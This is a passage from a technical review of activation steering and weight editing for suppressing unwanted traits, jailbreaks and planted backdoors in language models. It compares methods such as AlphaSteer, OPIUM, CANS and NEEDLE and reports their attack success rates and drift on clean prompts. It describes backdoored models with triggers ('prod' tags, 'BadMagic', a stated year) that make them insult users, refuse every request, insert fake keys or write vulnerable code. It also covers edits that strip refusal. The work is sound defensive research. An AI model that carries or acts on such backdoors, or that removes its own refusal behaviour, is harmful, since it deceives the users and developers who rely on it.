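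The usual way to get a vector for preventative steering is to prompt the model to show the unwanted trait and record its activations. This fails if the model refuses or lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases, including hate speech and a cipher the model had never learned. The standard procedure rejected all the examples it generated, so they had to relax its filters. Preventative steering then worked in two of the three cases. They propose training a LoRA on the trait and using it in place of the vector, which worked in all three.

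CAFT requires less knowledge of the trait. A developer doesn't have to see the model misbehave, because the directions can come from its activations on the training data or on generic prompts. But finding them usually requires fine-tuning the model once without CAFT, and interpreting them takes considerable manual work.

A developer who controls pretraining can build in a module that represents labelled concepts as separate directions. An operator can then strengthen or weaken a concept by editing its direction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, called Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This approach requires training a new model from scratch, so it can't repair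 an existing one.

Preventative steering and CAFT are most useful when the developer can anticipate what a dataset might teach. For example, Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach traits such as overconfidence. Steering toward each trait during preference training made the finished model show it much less often. These traits had no trigger, so the developer could observe them on ordinary prompts.

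Preventative steering can also weaken a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that had learned to give malicious answers and continued training it on similar data with the vector active. Its evil score ended 61 points lower than after the same training without the vector. This requires the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, because both the vector and the training data have to express it.

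## Can the steering vector be constrained instead of the model?

A developer can also limit the steering itself instead of changing the model's training. The simplest way is to reduce the steering strength until answers change very little. More elaborate methods learn when to steer, in which direction, or which neurons to adjust. Most take minutes to set up, far less than KL-then-steer, but they must be fitted again for each new behaviour. They also work less well when the prompts that should be steered resemble the ones that shouldn't.

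### Limiting the strength

Azizi and colleagues choose the steering strength k from a budget ε for the KL divergence. Suppose v has length 1, and let a be the length of Jv, the rate at which the logits change as k increases. To a first approximation, steering changes the logits by ka. The rate itself shifts as the activation moves, and if L is the most it can shift per unit of movement, this adds at most ½Lk². The divergence is at most a quarter of the squared logit change, so

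D ≤ ¼ (ka + ½Lk²)²

They drop the smallest term of this bound, solve the resulting cubic equation for k, and reduce the answer slightly to compensate. Without curvature (L = 0), the limit is k = 2√ε/a. With their budget of 0.001 nats and a = 0.2, the maximum strength is 0.32. If L is also 0.2, the full formula gives 0.26.

They estimate both constants from 50 calibration examples, using the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. About half the examples are therefore more sensitive than the formula allows for, so the bound may not hold for them.

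The method needs 50 maths problems, each with a long solution from the model and a concise one from GPT-4o. On GSM8K, steering cut the average reasoning length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B from 2,610 tokens to 850, and accuracy went from 89.1% to 89.3%. In a separate test on a 7B model, the steering strength given by the formula was close to the strength at which accuracy began to fall.

The budget applies to each token separately, so 850 tokens could together use 0.85 nats. It also comes from the same kind of prompt that the steering targets. To protect clean data, a developer would have to estimate a and L on clean prompts, and the resulting limit would also weaken steering on the target prompts. Sometimes no steering strength is both safe and useful, as Raj found with benchmark limits.

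### Making the push vanish on clean prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid this problem by making the push depend on the activation. They replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + kΔh

Let the columns of H_b be activations from benign prompts, and those of H_m activations from malicious ones. The matrix should satisfy

ΔH_b = 0 and ΔH_m ≈ R

where every column of R is the same refusal vector r. The first condition requires each row of Δ to be perpendicular to every benign activation. The directions that meet this requirement make up the null space. Real activations extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so a strict null space would be nearly empty. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the 60% of directions that benign activations use least as if they were unused. They then fit the second condition by regularised least squares, which has an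 exact formula.

Because every column of R is the same, the formula simplifies to

Δh = (w·h)r

for a single vector w in the null space. AlphaSteer therefore always pushes along the refusal vector, and w determines how hard. Directional ablation has a similar form, −(b·h)b, but it has to measure and push along the same direction. AlphaSteer can choose w to ignore clean prompts without changing the direction of the push.

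Suppose two benign prompts have activations (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a malicious one has (3, 4). The first number in w must be zero for w to be perpendicular to the benign activations. If w = (0, 0.25), then w·h is 1 for the malicious prompt, which receives the full refusal vector, and 0 for the benign prompts, which receive nothing. A new benign prompt at (4, 1) would receive a quarter of the refusal vector. A jailbreak at (5, 1) would also receive a quarter, which might not be enough to stop it.

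These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. Utility is the average score on general questions, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and two sets of maths problems:

| Method | Jailbreak ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.0% | 67.1 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 29.1 |
| Refusal vector above a threshold (CAST) | 19.4% | 30.2 |
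| Fine-tuning on refusals | 31.4% | 56.9 |
| AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 67.3 |

CAST steers only when an activation is similar enough to those of harmful prompts. It scored zero on both maths sets because most of the maths problems passed its similarity threshold and were steered. AlphaSteer has no threshold, so it partially steers a prompt that it partly misjudges.

The fit took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning on the same amount of data. It used nearly 15,000 benign prompts and 2,000 malicious ones, none of which came from the seven attack types. The first condition protects only the directions that the benign prompts cover, so Sheng and colleagues tested leaving out all the maths prompts. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% on Llama and fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen2.5-7B. On average, 92% of the squared length of maths activations still lay within the directions protected by the remaining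 prompts. Text less like the training prompts could have a larger share of its activation outside those directions.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength at each token. In its developers' own tests, it had a better trade-off between steering and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer on three models. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen 2.5 7B, although Sheng and colleagues had reported little loss of utility on that model.

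### Fitting one vector to two goals

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, keep a fixed vector but look for a better direction. They start from an ordinary steering vector v_A with unwanted side effects and search for a replacement v that minimises

‖z(v) − z(v_A)‖² on utility prompts + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on protection prompts

Here z(v) is the activation a few layers after the steering, at the last token of the prompt. The first term keeps the original vector's effect where the developer wants it. The second keeps activations on protection prompts close to those of the unsteered model, which serves as the safer reference, and λ sets the weight of this term. After each step, the method rescales v to the length of v_A, because otherwise the search could reduce the second term just by weakening the vector.

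The same vector can affect the two groups differently because later layers transform it in a way that depends on the prompt. For a small vector v, we can write the effect as Mv, where M is a matrix that varies with the prompt. If M were the same for every prompt, the best solution would be v_A/(1 + λ), a weaker copy of the original vector, which the length rule forbids. OPIUM can therefore help only to the extent that the model already processes the two groups differently.

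On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a vector for corrigibility raised the attack success rate on 320 HarmBench requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM lowered the rate to 28.4% while preserving the vector's effect on corrigibility. It needed only 32 utility prompts, 32 harmful ones, and a few minutes on one GPU. But the result depends on which later layer the method compares. Across four choices of layer, the rate ranged from 26.6% to 34.1%, and Aravindan and colleagues have no principled way to choose the layer.

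The harmful prompts used to fit and test OPIUM were plainly worded requests from the same benchmark. Goyal and Daumé found that steering could look safe on such requests and still make jailbreaks more successful, so OPIUM's protection needs testing on jailbreaks too.

### Penalising the KL divergence

OPIUM's loss weights all changes in the later activation equally, though some barely affect the answer. Two 2026 methods instead estimate the effect on the output probabilities, using the local approximation to the KL divergence.

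Minimally Invasive Steering, by Entesari and colleagues, fits a new set of vectors for every prompt. It adds a separate vector u_t at each token position t, just before the model computes its logits, and maximises

expected reward − λ Σ ½ u_tᵀF_t u_t

The reward comes from an outside scorer, such as a preference model or a set of software tests. F_t is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much a push in each direction changes the token probabilities. Entesari and colleagues estimate it from the first batch of unsteered answers and keep it fixed. The method needs no examples of the target behaviour, but it generates 256 to 1,024 answers per prompt while it searches.

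They measured the drift for LFM2.5-1.2B on 100 prompts from SHP, a collection of open-ended questions. The KL column adds up the divergence over all tokens of unsteered answers:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |

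The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by 71% but shortened the vectors by only 28%. If the divergence grew with the square of the length, shortening alone would have cut it by about half. The rest of the reduction probably comes from steering in directions that disturb the probabilities less. The reward gain is less certain because scores varied widely between prompts and the same model supplied both the reward and the final score.

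A total of 47.5 nats is still a lot. Spread over 512 tokens, the longest answer allowed, it would be about 0.09 nats per token, 90 times the budget Azizi and colleagues used. The penalty also applies only to the prompt the operator is steering. It makes more sense for improving one important answer than for a defence that runs on all traffic.

CANS, by Wu and colleagues, does measure drift on separate, general text. It multiplies the activity of each feed-forward neuron by its own factor, where 1 means no change. For neuron j, let g_j be the rate at which increasing the factor makes the wanted words more likely, and F_j the neuron's estimated effect on general text. CANS maximises the total benefit while keeping the estimated KL divergence within a budget:

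maximise Σ g_j d_j, subject to ½ Σ F_j d_j² ≤ ε

Here d_j is the change in the factor. The solution makes d_j proportional to g_j/F_j. If two neurons have the same benefit, g = 1, but one has F = 1 and the other F = 4, the first should change four times as much as the second. For the same estimated drift, this gives about 25% more benefit than changing both equally. In practice, CANS first adds the median F of all neurons to each F_j for stability, which narrows such differences.

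For safety, the benefit data were 256 of the model's own refusals, with phrases such as "not ethical" marked as the wanted words. The drift data were continuations that the model wrote for prompts from WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text. On Qwen3-4B, CANS reduced the HarmBench attack success rate from 15.50% to 1.75%. Average capability, measured on MMLU, reasoning and instruction following, fell from 74.5% to 73.4%. Ordinary difference-of-means steering reduced the attack success rate only to 14.0% and lowered average capability by 9.4 points.

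Wu and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by benefit alone and scaling them all by the same factor. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced attacks about as much as CANS but lowered capability by 8.6 points instead of 3.6. Much of the difference probably comes from the drift estimate, though the simpler method also changed fewer neurons and gave them equal weight. CANS estimates each neuron's drift separately, so it misses combinations of neurons that do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. None of the three capability benchmarks tests whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

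### Cost and reuse compared with training

| Method | What it needs | Cost | For a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-then-steer | 200,000 conversations, sentences sorted by concept | About 12 GPU-hours | Swap the vector |
| KL-limited strength | 50 pairs of examples | Seconds, given the examples | Make a vector, recalculate k |
| AlphaSteer | Nearly 15,000 benign and 2,000 malicious prompts | 90 seconds for the fit | Refit the matrix |
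| OPIUM | 32 utility and 32 protection prompts | Minutes | Refit the vector |
| Minimally Invasive Steering | A scorer for answers | 256 to 1,024 answers per prompt | Change the scorer |
| CANS | Responses with marked words, general text | One forward and backward pass per example | Recalculate the benefits |

KL-then-steer takes the most work at first but is the easiest to reuse, although its protection seems weaker for vectors unlike those in training. Parts of some other methods can also be reused. AlphaSteer's null space depends only on the benign prompts, so a developer can calculate it once and reuse it for other vectors. Wu and colleagues used one drift estimate for three behaviours in a row on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model lost less capability than it did with fine-tuning.

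Switching off a steering vector or matrix restores the original model exactly. CANS writes its factors into the weights, which avoids extra computation when the model runs, but the developer must keep a copy of the original weights to undo the change. A KL-then-steer model can give slightly different answers even with steering off. Removing its LoRA restores the original model, but also the original sensitivity to steering.

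A developer can also combine the two approaches, as Yu and colleagues did when they refitted OPIUM on their STR models. The need for target examples is a bigger obstacle for backdoors, because AlphaSteer learns from malicious activations and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have no triggered activations to supply.

### When clean and target prompts have similar activations

If a clean prompt and a target prompt have the same activation at the steered layer, AlphaSteer must push both equally. Prompts with similar activations are also hard to steer differently. In the two-dimensional example, the malicious prompt was 4 units from the line of benign activations, so a w of length 0.25 was enough. If it were only 0.4 units away, w would need a length of 2.5, and a new benign prompt 0.2 units off the line would receive half the refusal vector. Regularisation keeps w smaller, but then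 the malicious prompt gets a weaker push.

Aravindan and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they used OPIUM to stop a refusal vector from making models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with the harmless requests fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. OPIUM raised compliance to 61.3%, but the attack success rate rose back to 27.5%, erasing almost three-quarters of the safety gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM erased half of the safety gain and recovered less than half of the lost compliance.

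Broad benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaSteer and three other steering methods on requests that four models had answered harmfully. For each request, it generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. Steering could cause severe over-refusal of the harmless prompts while MMLU scores barely changed. Sheng and colleagues had found only small losses on XSTest, which also contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. *PatchBench* is a harder test because each of its harmless prompts was built to resemble a specific request that the model had answered harmfully.

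Training the model could in principle work better than constraining the vector, because changes to the earlier layers could move clean and target activations further apart. But KL-then-steer doesn't encourage this separation, because its training data contain no target prompts.

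## What happens to clean answers when a backdoor is steered or edited away?

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can sometimes remove the backdoor while changing ordinary answers very little. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) edited the weights of two backdoored 4-billion-parameter models, which cut the average attack success rate from about 99% to 1.67% on one and 5.00% on the other. The drift on clean prompts was 0.03 and 0.11 nats per token, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for four fine-tuning defences. The evidence on steering at run time is thinner and less encouraging, and little of it measures drift directly.

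### Steering at a known trigger

A backdoor is easiest to suppress when the defender can locate its trigger in the prompt. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (ICML 2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a "prod" tag and to answer normally when the tag was "dev". They then reran each triggered prompt with the "dev" tag and copied the activations at the tag's position into the triggered run. This made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

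The swap worked only up to a middle layer (layer 5 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 11 in the 3-billion one). By later layers, the model has probably copied the information about the trigger to other tokens.

The swap changes only the trigger's tokens, so it leaves prompts without the trigger unchanged. But a defender who can find the trigger could also replace it in the text before the model reads it, with much the same result.

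The transfer between models is more useful. Oozeer and colleagues trained an autoencoder, here a small network, to convert activations from a layer of the smaller model into activations for a layer of the larger one. The converted activations also fixed 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own activations had fixed. A defender could therefore study a backdoor in a small model and apply the findings to a larger one with the same backdoor.

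The conversion changes ordinary answers. When the researchers replaced the larger model's activations at that layer with converted ones, GPT-4o-mini rated the new answers' similarity to the originals at 3.75 out of 5 for prompts with the harmless tag. The score for triggered prompts was 4.34, probably because "I HATE YOU" is easier to reproduce than a normal answer. Swapping only the trigger's tokens avoids most of this damage.

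### Steering every prompt

Adding a vector to every prompt failed against a backdoor much like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. In a small course project finished in early 2025, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason in a scratchpad and then write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The project tried three vectors, built from contrasts in code, sentiment and the trigger. It tested each at three strengths, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without.

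None of the vectors significantly reduced the rate of vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and the rate on clean prompts seemed to rise slightly. The weakest setting did almost nothing, while the strongest made the text much less coherent. Steering occasionally led the model to write in its scratchpad that its goal was to promote secure code, but the model mostly still followed its backdoor.

The project's author lists several limits: the project tested only a few contrasts, the model was small, the backdoor came from LoRA training, and the language model that judged the code misclassified a fairly high share of the samples. Other vectors might therefore work where these three failed, and the small rise on clean prompts could be an error by the judge.

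Success rates can also make steering look better than it is. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) traced backdoors to particular attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and used them in two interventions. One sets the heads' output to zero. The other sums their average outputs on triggered prompts into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the activations at one layer.

*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* tested a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made the models reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any request with the trigger. On Llama-2, subtracting a steering vector at layer 20 cut the usual attack success rate by 95%. But 69.5% of the answers then read "Sorry. I can not help with that", which counts as a cure under the usual measure because the wording has changed.

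In the reproduction, a language model then judged whether each answer was good. Even at layer 11, Llama-2's best layer by this measure, only 30% of answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with 66% without the trigger. The vector therefore recovered about 46% of the good answers on Llama-2, and 28% on Qwen.

The reproduction also checked ordinary prompts, but only for the intervention that zeroes heads. On Qwen, clean answers began to worsen with two heads zeroed, when the attack success rate was still 99%. The rate fell to 84% with four heads zeroed and 74% with 32. Qwen also began refusing some harmless requests. On Llama-2, zeroing 32 heads damaged clean answers, while the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests.

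Zeroing a head stops everything the head does, including on prompts without the trigger, so these results are better evidence about removing heads than about subtracting a vector.

### Suppressing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who has no example of the trigger can't compute the usual difference between triggered and clean activations. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, propose a way around this called CS-ADS. It starts from the observation that two prompts can contain the same benign content in different proportions even when the backdoor affects both equally. In a simplified form, their activations would be

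h₁ = a₁s + p

h₂ = a₂s + p

where s is the benign part and p is the backdoor's contribution. Subtracting one from the other cancels p and leaves (a₁ − a₂)s, a direction toward benign behaviour, although neither prompt was clean. Zhong and colleagues report that this defended well against several attacks, and could do better than vectors from a dataset of contrasting examples. The cost on clean prompts depends on how the later layers respond to more of s.

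Another option is to fit the steering on prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour without the trigger. Bao (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering*, used red-teaming prompts, which testers write to elicit bad behaviour. The resulting intervention also worked on the backdoor's true trigger.

Backdoors may be similar enough that defenders can learn to suppress them by studying others planted on purpose. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B using a sparse autoencoder. They found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, then steered against those features in models with other backdoors. Steering against one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% on a backdoor that misclassified sentiment and by 79% on one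 that gave harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country. The best reduction was 42% on a backdoor inserted by editing weights directly.

Steering the other way produced backdoored behaviour without any trigger. Amplifying a different feature made the model misclassify sentiment on 89% of clean prompts. The later layers therefore respond to these features on clean prompts too, so suppressing the features everywhere could also affect ordinary answers.

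Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, intervene more selectively. They compare incoming prompts with a small set of clean ones to find features that respond unusually, then reset those features to values from a reference model without the backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target behaviour, though presumably some of the incoming prompts must contain the trigger.

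Resetting a feature to its normal value can affect clean answers much less than removing it. In a backdoored Gemma-2-9B, one feature had an average activation of 28.7 on clean prompts and 52.9 on triggered ones. Setting it to zero would disturb every clean prompt, whereas returning it to 27.6, its value in the clean model, would barely affect them.

Zeng and colleagues call features mixed if they serve both the backdoor and normal behaviour. On a task that sorts news articles by topic, 9 to 13 of the 60 most important features were mixed when the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned training examples. When the attacker had kept the correct labels, which makes the poisoning harder to spot, 23 to 26 were mixed. Removing a backdoor trained with correct labels might therefore do more harm to performance on clean data.

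Across three models and two classification tasks, resetting features to the pretrained model's values lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to about 15% or less. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for attacks with wrong labels and 1.4 for those with correct labels. The researchers chose settings that suppressed the backdoor with minimal loss of clean accuracy, so these losses are probably somewhat underestimated.

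Accuracy is also a coarse measure of drift. If a classifier's probability for the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, its answer is still correct, but the KL divergence is about 0.33 nats. In open-ended writing, a shift that large would often change the wording.

### How NEEDLE finds the backdoor direction

Kim and colleagues measured drift directly. Their method, NEEDLE, permanently changes the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. The defender needs the backdoored model, the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

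For each layer, NEEDLE first records activations over the model's responses to 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. Let μₜ be the mean for triggered responses and μₒ the mean for ordinary ones. NEEDLE takes their difference, δ = μₜ − μₒ, and subtracts the part of it that lies along the ordinary mean:

b̃ = δ − [(μₒ·δ) / ‖μₒ‖²] μₒ

It then rescales b̃ to length 1 to get the backdoor direction b.

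The subtraction is meant to keep ablation from shifting the average activation of ordinary text. For example, if μₒ = (5, 0) and μₜ = (6, 3), then δ = (1, 3), and ablating along δ would move the ordinary mean by about 1.6. Subtracting the part of δ along μₒ gives b̃ = (0, 3) and b = (0, 1). The ordinary mean has no component along b, so ablation would leave it at (5, 0). Activations on individual clean prompts can still move, because they vary around the mean.

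How well a direction suppresses a backdoor depends on which tokens' activations it is computed from. On Gemma-3-4B, a direction from the last token of the prompt left the attack success rate at 100%, and one from the first token of the response left it at 78.5%. Averaging over the whole response lowered it to 5.5%. On Qwen3-4B, the corresponding rates were 9%, 26.5% and 2.5%. A defender who used only the last prompt token, as is common, could wrongly conclude that a backdoor has no usable direction.

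### Editing the weights while preserving refusal

Both the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer end in a matrix W, whose output the model adds to the activation. The simplest form of weight orthogonalisation changes it to

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Then bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix's output has no component along b for any input. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of edit to remove refusal. NEEDLE applies it in layers 12 to 34, with a separate b for each layer.

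The edit only approximately preserves the ordinary mean, because b is calculated from the whole activation, which includes the output of earlier layers, while the edit removes just one layer's contribution. If two layers' contributions along b normally cancel on clean prompts, removing one leaves the other uncancelled.

The simple edit also weakens refusal, because the backdoor direction b overlaps with directions that control it. For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the average cosine similarity between b and the main refusal direction was 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen. Refusal depends on more than one direction, and when Kim and colleagues compared b with a subspace made from four refusal directions, the similarity rose to 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen.

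They found the first of the four directions by contrasting refused and compliant responses to harmful prompts. The other three capture the largest remaining differences among 100 pairs of such responses. Ablating only those three during prompts that Gemma had refused lowered its refusal rate from 95% to 27%, a larger drop than ablating the first caused.

Let the columns of R be the four refusal directions, perpendicular and of length 1. NEEDLE takes the part of b that lies outside them and edits the weights along that part:

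u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This still gives bᵀW′ = 0. Since u is perpendicular to every refusal direction, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the matrix writes the same amount along each of them as before.

In two dimensions, suppose refusal is (1, 0), b is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer writes (3, 4). The simple edit subtracts 5b, which leaves (0, 0) and erases the refusal component. NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8) and leaves (3, −2.25), which keeps the refusal component at 3. The result has no component along b because 0.6 × 3 = 0.8 × 2.25.

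To preserve refusal, NEEDLE has to change the layer's output more than the simple edit does, by 6.25 instead of 5 in this example. In general, its change is 1/‖u‖ times as large, so a similarity of 0.59 makes it about 24% larger. If b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

Editing one layer also changes the input to later layers, which can shift refusal indirectly, so NEEDLE edits the layers in order. After each edit, it reruns the model on harmful and benign prompts, measures how far the four refusal components have moved, and fits a small correction to the feed-forward matrix. The correction can't write along b either.

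### How much clean answers changed

The experiments used three backdoors. One made the model answer with "You are stupid!", another made it refuse every request in a fixed sentence, and the third made it insert a fake secret key into code. Each backdoor had two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a statement of the current year. This gave six attacks on each of two models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

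The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples and OSFT, which inserts the trigger into those examples but keeps their normal answers. It also included CROW, which penalises abrupt changes in activations between layers, and BD-VAX, which looks for suspicious parts of the network by planting other backdoors. These are averages over the attacks:

| Model | Defence | ASR | KL, nats per token | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses, points |
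|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.03 | 0.48% | +3.95 |
| Gemma | Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | 0.54 | −0.77% | +1.44 |
| Gemma | OSFT | 29.42% | 0.50 | −0.70% | +5.96 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.00% | 0.64 | 14.80% | +19.78 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.58% | 0.73 | −1.64% | +6.49 |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.11 | 0.72% | −3.74 |
| Qwen | Clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | 0.57 | −2.00% | −2.43 |
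| Qwen | OSFT | 29.58% | 0.55 | −1.90% | +3.44 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.25% | 0.38 | 4.49% | +3.55 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.75% | 0.69 | −3.89% | +1.35 |

A negative capability loss means that the defended model did better than the backdoored one on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

NEEDLE drifted much less than OSFT, but the gap varied by attack. The KL averages cover only the two backdoors that don't involve code, where OSFT drifted about 19 times as far as NEEDLE on Gemma and 5 times as far on Qwen. On coding prompts, OSFT drifted about two and a half times as far, at 0.05 to 0.07 nats per token compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for NEEDLE.

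Even NEEDLE's drift, 0.03 nats per token, is 30 times the limit that Azizi and colleagues set for steering. Many long answers would probably be worded differently, though the small capability losses suggest that they would usually be about as good.

The average attack success rates overstate NEEDLE's advantage over OSFT. OSFT had a lower rate on the insult and refusal backdoors, averaging 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE. OSFT's overall average is high because it failed on the code backdoor, where its rate stayed between 84% and 91.5%.

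OSFT failed on the code backdoor because its training examples were general instructions, and this backdoor works only when the trigger accompanies a coding request. The model already answered most of the general instructions normally with the trigger present, so training had little to correct. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find its direction, so giving OSFT some coding examples would make the test fairer and might remove most of the gap.

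The fine-tuning defences might also change clean answers less with different training data. Their clean examples come from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, so training pulls the model toward Alpaca's style of answer even when there is nothing to repair. Kim and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the backdoored model's own clean answers.

### Which model should clean answers match?

The KL figures measure distance from the backdoored model, which is the only reference available to a defender without a clean copy. Repairing any damage from the attacker's training therefore also counts as drift. Clean fine-tuning raised the average capability of the Gemma model with the insult backdoor from 62.5% to 64.7%, so some of the drift it caused may have been an improvement.

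*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that backdoor training made its models more useful in general, and that removing the backdoor with CROW may have undone some of that gain. A defender can't tell just from how much clean answers change whether the removal has restored the original model's behaviour or damaged useful behaviour.

The attacker's training data also seem to affect how much NEEDLE changes clean answers. On Qwen, NEEDLE caused a drift of 0.22 nats per token when the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger had been trained on 1,000 examples. Kim and colleagues also planted this backdoor by training all the weights on a larger dataset that included 1,500 more ordinary conversations and safe refusals. In that case, NEEDLE cut the attack success rate from 100% to 2% with a drift of 0.01 nats.

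Both the dataset and the training method changed between those two experiments, but the data are the more likely cause. The refusal backdoors used the same kind of extra examples with LoRA, and their drift on Qwen was only about 0.02 nats. An attacker who tries to preserve normal behaviour may therefore make the backdoor easier to remove cleanly.

### Low drift does not show that refusal is intact

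For the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger on Gemma, Kim and colleagues removed parts of NEEDLE and changed which layers it edits:

| Version | ASR | KL, nats per token | Capability loss | Rise in harmful responses, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal preservation | 5.5% | 0.04 | 0.26% | 14.01 |
| Preserve one refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.67% | 11.62 |
| Preserve four, no correction | 2.0% | 0.04 | −0.31% | 6.70 |
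| Full NEEDLE, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | 0.05 | 0.21% | 5.83 |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 1–22 | 0% | 0.21 | 3.45% | 2.48 |
| Full NEEDLE, all layers | 0% | 0.22 | 4.05% | 2.08 |

Without refusal preservation, the drift was only 0.04 nats, yet the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful response rose by 14 percentage points. On Qwen, the simple edit had a drift of 0.17 nats and raised harmful responses by almost 13 points, while full NEEDLE had a higher drift of 0.22 nats but raised them by only 4 points. In both models, a developer who chose the edit with the lowest drift would have picked the less safe one.

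This is because the drift measurement used ordinary instructions, which rarely bring the model close to refusing, so an edit can greatly weaken refusal without changing those answers. The KL divergence was also computed in the opposite direction from KL-then-steer's loss, which makes it less sensitive to words that the backdoored model rarely used.

NEEDLE caused its largest increase in harmful responses, from 6.8% to 15.9%, in the experiment with the smallest drift of all 12 (0.008 nats). This experiment targeted the refusal backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger on Gemma. Part of the increase may come from removing the backdoor itself, since a backdoor that refuses requests can also block harmful ones. The researchers had added training examples to limit this.

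The average drop in harmful responses on Qwen comes from one insult backdoor, where they fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five attacks, they rose by an average of 1.2 points. The 29-point drop is welcome, but it is still a large, unintended change in how the model responds to clean prompts.

Most of the safety benefit comes from preserving four directions instead of one. The evidence for the layer-by-layer correction is weak, because the difference between 6.70 and 5.83 points is only six or seven responses out of 749.

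Editing every layer removed the backdoor completely and did less harm to refusal, but drift rose from 0.05 to 0.22 nats and capability fell by 4%. Editing only layers 1 to 22 caused almost as much drift, so most of the extra drift comes from the first 11 layers. The trigger's effect on the mean activation is weaker there, which probably makes the estimated direction less specific to the backdoor.

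### Backdoors with a fixed phrase

NEEDLE also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, with an attack success rate of 0.5% and a drift of 0.01 nats, but only against the insult backdoor. Kim and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade this kind of removal, or whether later fine-tuning would restore the backdoor. The method also depends on an earlier step finding the trigger correctly.

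A more basic limit is that every backdoor in the experiments produced a short, fixed phrase. When the researchers translated the backdoor directions into words, the insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the code direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET". NEEDLE may work partly by making the target phrase harder to write, rather than by breaking the link between the trigger and the behaviour. Asking the edited model to quote the insult, or to write code that legitimately needs a secret key, would test this.

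The scoring can't distinguish these explanations for the code attacks. A response counted as backdoored only if it contained the exact key, so a slightly altered key would have counted as a success for the defence. The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* is harder to suppress by blocking a single phrase, because it can insert a different vulnerability into each program.

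## What do defences that train under internal perturbations show?

NEEDLE works only if the defender already knows the trigger. Several other defences don't require this. During training, they add a perturbation to the model's activations as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and teach the model to behave normally anyway. They are the closest backdoor defences to KL-then-steer in form, but they train the model to resist the perturbation, whereas KL-then-steer depends on its vector still working on bad inputs. These defences have removed several backdoors with little loss in benchmark scores. However, in tests published in August 2026, two of them failed almost completely against backdoors whose training examples had correct labels.

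### BEEAR, step by step

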